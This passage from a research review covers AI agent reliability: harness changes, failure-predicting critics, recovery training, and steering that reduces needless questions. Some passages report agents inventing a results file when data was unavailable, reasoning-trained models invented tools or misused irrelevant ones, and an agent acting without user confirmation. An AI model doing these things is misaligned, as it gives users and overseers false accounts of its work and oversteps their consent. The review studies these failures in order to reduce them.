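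In a small test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. Without the change, Qwen3-8B wrote a results file in two of six runs and Qwen3-32B in three, and the contents must have been invented. With the change, neither model wrote one, and both reported the problem every time. When the service failed only temporarily, the change increased Qwen3-32B's successes from three of six runs to all six, while Qwen3-8B's fell from three to two. Six runs per model are too few to establish that the larger model benefits more.

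Advising an agent to retry is also risky for some tools. If a refund goes through but the confirmation gets lost, a second call may pay the customer twice. Operators should limit such advice to tools that only read data, or to systems that detect duplicate requests.

### Warning an agent that it is about to fail

An operator might prefer to step in before an agent fails. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict from a partial run whether the agent would fail. Given one case from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time.

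When the critic estimated the risk of failure at above 60%, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or warned the agent that the action might lead to failure and asked it to reconsider. It could intervene up to three times per run. The team tested each method with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence. The table shows the range of effects across these four versions, in percentage points, with each agent's usual success rate in brackets.

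| Agent | HotPotQA (questions needing several facts) | GAIA | ALFWorld (simulated household chores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −4 to 0 (70%) | −11 to −3 (34%) | −1 to +1 (15%) |
| Qwen3-8B | −7 to −2 (57%) | −10 to −4 (19%) | +1 to +3 (6%) |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | −29 to −26 (64%) | −34 to −30 (47%) | −1 to +1 (16%) |

The GAIA results for GLM and Qwen are uncertain, because a test on 30 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. MiniMax did much worse with an accurate critic, and its losses are far too large to be due to chance. The only clear gain in the trial was under 3 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld.

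The reason is the same trade-off that limits added instructions. Let p be the agent's success rate without the critic, r the share of its failures that the critic turns into successes (the recovery rate), and d the share of its successes that the critic turns into failures (the disruption rate). The critic helps only if (1 − p)r > pd, which rearranges to p < r/(r + d). If d is twice r, for example, the agent must fail more than two-thirds of its tasks for the critic to help. Vasudev and colleagues use p for the failure rate, so their condition looks reversed but is equivalent.

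### How bad is MiniMax's ratio?

Vasudev and colleagues report a disruption-to-recovery ratio of 7.3 to 1 for MiniMax and 1.5 to 1 for GLM. If 7.3 is the disruption rate divided by the recovery rate, the critic can help MiniMax only when MiniMax's success rate without the critic is below 1/(1 + 7.3), or about 12%.

But the paper describes the ratio as the number of tasks spoiled for each task rescued, which is a different quantity when the agent succeeds more often than it fails. The HotPotQA results fit this second meaning. The team estimates that a critic with perfect foresight would raise MiniMax's score there by 4 points. The real critic lowered it by 26 points, so it must have spoiled about 30 tasks in 100 while rescuing 4, a ratio close to 7.3. MiniMax normally solved 64 of the 100, so the critic spoiled about 47% of those (d) and rescued about 11% of the other 36 (r). The break-even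 success rate is therefore about 19%.

A third figure comes from the paper's combined counts for HotPotQA and GAIA:

| Agent | Recovery rate (r) | Disruption rate (d) | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 25% | 15% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 22% | 44% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 12% | 35% | 25% |

These counts are hard to reconcile with the main results, because MiniMax's 61 rescued tasks and 62 spoiled ones would leave its success rate almost unchanged. The exact threshold is therefore uncertain, but MiniMax was well above all three estimates on both benchmarks.

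The table also wrongly predicts that the critic would help GLM and Qwen on GAIA, where both were well below their break-even rates. The prediction fails because it assumes that an agent's r and d on one kind of task will hold on another. The formula itself only counts tasks, so it can't be wrong.

The team recommends measuring both on about 50 tasks before using a critic. That is sensible, but so few tasks give only rough estimates. Qwen solved about 11% of the ALFWorld pilot tasks, so each run had only about five successes that the critic could turn into failures.

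Such a pilot also needs a plain rerun for comparison, because even a critic that did nothing would appear to rescue and spoil some tasks. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that picking the better of two ordinary runs would raise Qwen's HotPotQA score by 11 points, which implies that about 11 tasks in 100 change from success to failure between two runs and as many change the other way. In the one set of runs the paper details, the critic spoiled 11 of Qwen's tasks and rescued 7. Chance might explain most of these changes, but it can't explain MiniMax's.

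### Why an accurate warning did harm

All the observed disruptions occurred when the critic interrupted the agent in its first two steps, when it already had the right answer. In one run, Qwen immediately identified which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic interrupted, so Qwen began a search, which triggered another interruption, and Qwen ran out of steps without answering.

MiniMax seems especially prone to this. The share of its HotPotQA runs that ended with no answer rose from 3% to 46%, more than enough to account for the whole loss. Barring the critic from interrupting a final answer might prevent much of the loss, though the team did not test this.

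Vasudev and colleagues suggest that GLM did better partly because correcting the critic's overconfidence cut interruptions by 71% for GLM, compared with 3% for MiniMax. But without that correction, the critic interrupted GLM about 2.5 times per task and MiniMax about 2.8 times, and GLM still lost no more than 3 points on HotPotQA. The two agents must therefore also react differently to being interrupted.

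The warning's wording also affected the models differently. Replacing the standard warning with a specific explanation of the problem, written by the agent's own model, raised Qwen's success rate from 50% to 54%, still below its usual 57%, but lowered MiniMax's from 37% to 25%.

The critic's accuracy made little difference. At the same setting, Qwen succeeded 51% of the time when the critic chose when to interrupt it and 49% when it was interrupted equally often at random. Any interruption seems to do some harm, which good predictions only partly offset.

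The team found that larger agents were not consistently more robust. MiniMax-M2.1 is much larger than Qwen3-8B but was far less robust, so size alone does not protect an agent from bad interruptions. However, the comparison covers only three agents, each from a different developer, so it can't show that size has no effect.

### Swapping the whole harness

The trials above changed one part of the harness. Other researchers have swapped the entire harness while keeping the model fixed. These swaps can't show which part matters, but they can show whether the best harness depends on the model.

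Koc and colleagues found that the harnesses had nearly equal averages on everyday tasks, but their relative performance varied widely from model to model. Claude Code had the lowest average of the five harnesses but was the best for five of the twelve models. For seven models, the table compares the pass rate in Claude Code with the average in the other harnesses, calculated from the published scores.

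| Model | In Claude Code | Average in the other harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.4% | 64.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 63.5% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 38.1% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 63.0% | 61.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.9% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.8% | 38.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 39.2% | 34.4% |

Choosing Claude Code would lower GPT-6.1 Sol's score by about 10 points and raise Kimi's by about 5. Models working better in their own developer's harness doesn't explain this difference, since Kimi and DeepSeek come from neither Anthropic nor OpenAI.

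A harness can also cause a specific kind of failure. In eight of nine attempts at the restaurant task in Codex, OpenAI's harness, GPT-6.1 Sol failed only because it left out sources. In OpenClaw, this happened in one of nine attempts.

*Harness-Bench* contains the most extreme mismatch between model and harness. On its 274 general tasks, which give partial credit, Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. If the effects of model and harness added up, it would have scored about 50 in Goose (its own average of 52.8, plus Goose's average of 62.5, minus the overall average of 65.0), which is 24 points more than it did. Gemma-4-31B, which is almost the same size, varied by only 7 points across the seven harnesses, so size doesn't explain Qwen's sensitivity to the harness.

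The other eight models' scores varied by 5 to 9.5 points across harnesses in *Harness-Bench*, but some of that is chance, because each model did each task only once per harness. Liu and Han found that a rerun changed 13% of outcomes on their hard tasks. At that rate, seven identical harnesses would typically differ by about 4 points on pass-or-fail scores. *OfficePrism* (2026) ran ten models in five harnesses on office tasks and found a median gap of 8.6 points between a model's best and worst harness, some of which may also be chance. Liu and Han mention better evidence from a study of GAIA by Starace, which specified its analysis in advance and found that the harness's effect depended on the model.

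The best harness for a model may also depend on the task. OpenCode was Qwen3.8-27B's best harness in *Harness-Bench* but the worst of three in Liu and Han's software-repair test. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that Kimi did worse than expected in Codex on software repair but better than expected on a different benchmark. It also found that changing the harness could reverse the ranking of models.

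An operator who tests on suitable tasks will probably get a modest benefit from choosing a harness for each model. *Harness-Bench* chose the best harness for each model on one set of tasks and checked the choice on others. Compared with using one harness for every model, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 points and left average scores almost unchanged. Avoiding a bad match, such as Qwen3.8-27B in Goose, helps far more than finding the best one.

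## Evidence from training: same architecture, different reliability

DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 have the same architecture and number of parameters, yet V3.1 succeeds far more often as an agent. On KAMI, the benchmark of office tasks, V3 scored 59.4% and V3.1 scored 92.2%. Both scores come from *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, because Roig left DeepSeek's slow-running models out of the original KAMI study. KAMI scores are averages, so they don't measure consistency directly, but an agent that succeeds 92.2% of the time must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.71.

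Model size can't explain any of this 33-point gain. V3 scored about the same as Granite 4 Small (58.5%), which has about a twentieth as many parameters.

Roig attributes V3.1's advantage to reinforcement learning. But Roig also writes in the paper's limitations section that behavior can't be attributed to specific methods, because post-training (the tuning that follows a model's initial training on text) is kept secret. That caution is right because several things changed at once. The table combines DeepSeek's model card and launch announcement.

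| Change in V3.1 | Possible effect on KAMI |
|---|---|
| About 840 billion more tokens (word fragments) of training, to extend the context window | Fewer mistakes late in a long run |
| New post-training for tool use and multi-step tasks | More checking and better recovery |
| New chat template, the format that separates instructions, user messages and replies | A better or worse match with KAMI's harness |
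| Optional reasoning mode | No direct effect, since KAMI ran V3.1 with reasoning off |

The long-context training is a serious alternative explanation. DeepSeek had made the training phase for 32,000-token contexts ten times longer, and KAMI gave models without reasoning a context window of that length. Their runs typically used tens of thousands of tokens.

DeepSeek's own benchmark results fit the post-training explanation somewhat better. V3.1 without reasoning scored 66.0% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 45.4% for V3-0324, an update to V3. On a test of general knowledge, the score rose only from 90.5% to 91.8%. Training on tool use should produce gains concentrated in agent tasks, but better handling of long contexts could too. DeepSeek has published V3.1's base model, the version before post-training, so outside researchers could tune copies of it with and without reinforcement learning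 and compare them in the same harness.

### Training agents to recover

Several teams have run smaller trials that start from a known model and change only its training. They mostly use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example runs, or reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own scored attempts.

*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on its own failed tool calls. Whenever a call failed during training, a second model wrote a diagnosis of the error, and Qwen made several attempts to recover from that point. On the multi-turn part of BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark, Qwen's error recovery rate rose by 5.7 points and its overall accuracy rose from 42.75% to 46.75%. The method beat other forms of reinforcement learning, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. It also helped in most settings on τ-bench and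 its successor.

These gains are real but modest, and other trials suggest that reinforcement learning improves recovery but leaves it weak. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* tested 191 failed calls, some from the trained model's runs and some from the untrained model's. The trained model's next step failed to correct more than half of them. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compared 100 runs before and after reinforcement learning and found that agents recovered from errors more often and checked their own work more. Recovery was still their weakest skill, and the team thinks improving it may require dedicated training data.

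*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested such data on agents that operate a computer across several applications. The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 runs that recovered from a mistake. In one of *SecondChance*'s environments, the original model had corrected no errors without help. Starting from the same errors as the original, the fine-tuned model scored 13 to 17 points higher on recognizing them and 6 to 16 points higher on partially completing the task. It also improved on errors made by other agents, with the largest gains when it took over early. Full recovery from later points was still difficult.

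As a control, the team trained the same model on an equal amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows. The gains were much smaller than those from training on examples of recovery, so practice at the task alone does not explain the improvement.

*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, 2025) reports the largest gain, but its result is harder to interpret. It trained agents on more than 50,000 runs with annotated recoveries, and the reported recovery rate rose from 23.75% to 89.86%. The agent kept 95.2% of its recovery performance with tools it hadn't seen in training. However, while running, the agent also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and carries out the matching remedy, so the 66-point gain comes from the training and the lookup together.

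The training method may affect how well an agent copes with unfamiliar conditions. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), agents trained with supervised fine-tuning and agents trained with reinforcement learning both tolerated simple format changes. When the environment redirected them to a different tool or value, the agents trained with reinforcement learning kept exploring (above 0.86 on the paper's exploration score), while those trained with supervised fine-tuning scored near zero. An agent must explore to find another route, but exploring does not guarantee success.

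Adding tool failures to training can also make an agent perform worse. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tools fail at random while training a 3-billion-parameter agent, then tested it with working tools. Its performance held steady when up to 5% of calls failed in training, but dropped clearly at 10%.

### What replaces the failures that training removes

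Training that removes most of one type of failure can make a model's failure profile look worse on another. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one agent under clean conditions and another under randomly varied conditions, then tested both on temporary tool errors. The counts for varied conditions are calculated from the published percentages.

| Failure after a temporary tool error | Clean training | Varied training | Change |
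|---|---|---|---|
| Made no further call | 380 | 240 | −140 |
| Made a wrong call | 428 | 462 | +34 |
| Total | 808 | 702 | −106 |

Wrong calls rose from 53% to 66% of all failures, but their number rose by only 8%, so the percentages alone make this side effect look much larger than it was. Agents that had previously given up now tried again, and some of those attempts failed at the next stage.

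*SENTINEL* (2026) found a similar sequence when it repeatedly generated new training tasks from an agent's latest failures. Early on, the agent often left out a required action, such as using a calculator to compute a price difference. Later failures were subtler. For example, the agent identified the correct final action but carried it out without asking the user to confirm.

### More reasoning, more invented tools

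Training can also create a failure that the usual benchmarks don't detect. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests for 296 tools and withheld the tool each request needed. In one test the agent had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tests, the agent was supposed to admit that it couldn't do the task. A language model judged whether the agent instead invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

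The team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, with and without requiring it to reason before acting. They then tried two fixes on the version that reasons.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | False tool use, no tools | False tool use, irrelevant tool | Score on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to act directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
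| Trained to reason, then act | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Same, told to use only the tools provided | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Same, with further training in honesty | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

When trained to reason first, the model doubled its score on ordinary tool tasks. Its accuracy on BFCL's multi-turn tasks also rose, from 13.6% to 23.5%, and its scores on two instruction-following tests barely fell. But false tool use became almost universal, which an operator who checked only those benchmarks would have missed.

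Yin and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to reasoning, since the two training runs otherwise matched. But the model that acted directly also learned much less, so its milder side effect may reflect weaker training. The team saved copies of the model every 100 steps, so a fairer test would compare the direct version with an early copy of the reasoning version that had also reached 0.28.

The other evidence also links reasoning to false tool use, but it varies in strength. Training the original model only on math problems, without tools, also increased false tool use, which favors the reasoning explanation. With no tools available, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of false tool use was 62.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B raised all four measured rates, but only one increase, from 36.2% to 56.8% for the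 8B model with an irrelevant tool, is clearly larger than chance would explain. Larger size did not consistently reduce false tool use. With reasoning off, the 32B model misused irrelevant tools more often than the 8B model (46.6% compared with 36.2%).

This doesn't contradict Rabanser and colleagues' finding that reasoning models are generally more reliable, because their tests made tools fail temporarily but didn't remove the tool a task needed.

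The honesty training used pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In the preferred answer, the model used the tool if it was available and admitted it if the tool was missing. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing false tool use "unavoidably degrades utility", which is too strong a conclusion from one method on one model. The retrained model still did better on tool tasks than the original. It also still invented tools more often than the original, so the honesty training only partly reversed the earlier increase.

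### Steering a model away from needless questions

The broadest comparison across model families is in *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026), which studied a milder failure, where agents ask "Which draft do you mean?" when only one draft matches. Each task showed the agent three items and a one-line request. Every request appeared twice, once with items that made it clear and once with items that made it ambiguous.

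The study needed models that sometimes asked and sometimes acted on clear requests. Only five of thirteen candidate families qualified. Of the other eight, three always asked, two almost never asked, and three could not follow the reply format. The results therefore apply to a selected group, and the largest model in it, Phi-4, has 14 billion parameters.

Despite the title, a program with access to the right answers issued the interventions. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The team used the verdicts to examine each model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent the text so far at each layer. They found a pattern in them that distinguished runs where the model was about to ask from those where it was about to act.

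Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without altering its parameters. The team shifted the activations toward the "act" pattern just before the model began its reply. In each family, this turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into actions. Shifts along random patterns had almost no effect, but the team tested those only at a milder setting. At that setting, the "act" pattern changed 12% to 20% of the questions in four families and 75% in Phi-4.

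In four of the five families, the model's activations also correctly represented the request as clear, so better ambiguity detection would be the wrong fix for them. Phi-4 asked unnecessary questions less often, and when it did, its activations suggested real uncertainty.

For a practical test, the team steered Qwen2.5-3B only when it had registered that a request was clear but was about to ask a question anyway. In three repetitions with 200 new tasks each, total failures fell from 91 to 24, from 86 to 17, and from 95 to 16. Useful questions fell by only two to four out of about 93.

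The team also simulated a supervisor who watches some of the tasks, counting one unit of effort for each task watched and two more for each intervention. Steering reduced the supervisor's effort by 73%, 91% and 87%. Telling the model not to ask unnecessary questions didn't solve the problem, and effort rose by 20%, 1% and 11%. The 1% is probably noise, since chance partly determines which tasks the supervisor watches. The team compared steering with an instruction on only this model.

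### Editing the model instead

Steering requires access to the activations on every run. To make the fix permanent, the team trained each model on the program's corrections and on examples of the model's own good replies. One version of this training, a localized edit, changed only the layers around the point where steering had worked. The other, ordinary fine-tuning, used the same data but could change every layer.

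To pass, an edit had to halve the number of interventions and the supervisor's burden, lose no more than 10 of about 100 useful questions, and leave general ability nearly intact. The table shows how many repetitions passed.

| Model | Localized edit | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
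| Phi-4 (14B) | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The localized edit was the better choice only for Qwen. In Gemma, it stopped the model from asking any questions, even necessary ones. Ordinary fine-tuning passed in nine of ten attempts outside Qwen. In Qwen, it greatly reduced the supervisor's burden but removed 11 to 14 useful questions, just over the limit. The fine-tuned Qwen model also repeated questions the user had already answered in 9 to 15 of 100 tasks, which the original model had not done.

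After the first two models, the team proposed that a localized edit would work where the pattern for asking had little overlap with a general pattern for question-like replies. The overlap was low in Qwen and high in Gemma. OLMo-3 had the lowest overlap of all, but the edit failed there. The team then revised the rule to also consider how deep in the model the pattern lay. For Phi-4, the original rule predicted that the edit would pass, and the revised rule predicted that it would remove too many useful questions. Both predictions were wrong in the first repetition. The team had decided beforehand when to stop revising, and did not propose a third rule.

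The Phi-4 results were noisy, however. The burden fell by 28%, 49.5% and 72% in the three repetitions, so the third would have matched the original rule. Phi-4 asked few needless questions to begin with, and most of its burden came from watching, which falls slowly as failures become rarer.

The team originally planned to study a different failure, in which agents asked again after getting an answer. Three models did this in 45% to 67% of tasks. In the two that the team retested, the failure vanished when the harness showed the agent its own previous question, so the cause was missing text in the conversation. Training might have suppressed the failure without fixing that cause.

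### Does training carry across models better than instructions?

An operator can paste the same instruction into any model's prompt, but has to repeat the training for each model. The same training recipe might still work across models. The best evidence for this comes from Zavattari and colleagues. In four of the five model families they tested, models given ordinary fine-tuning passed at least two-thirds of the time. This result is encouraging, but it concerns one simple failure in a small artificial setting.

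In some trials, instructions have worked at least as widely across models. Nearly every model did better on KAMI's guided version of one database question, though that version also changed a column name and the threshold. Shayegani and colleagues tested nine models, and most were less likely to pursue a goal blindly when told to consider the consequences.

Yin and colleagues compared honesty training directly with an instruction and found that training reduced false tool use in Qwen2.5-7B far more, though earlier training had caused much of the failure. For needless questions, Zavattari and colleagues compared the instruction with steering, not with training. They tested the localized edit separately on the same model, Qwen2.5-3B, and it cut the supervisor's burden by 84% to 86%, whereas the instruction had increased it. Each of these results comes from one model and a single short instruction.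 Together they are reasonable evidence that training can change behavior that a short instruction does not, but only weak evidence that training fixes transfer better across models. Testing that would require applying both kinds of fix to the same failure in several model families and measuring how much useful behavior each one removes.
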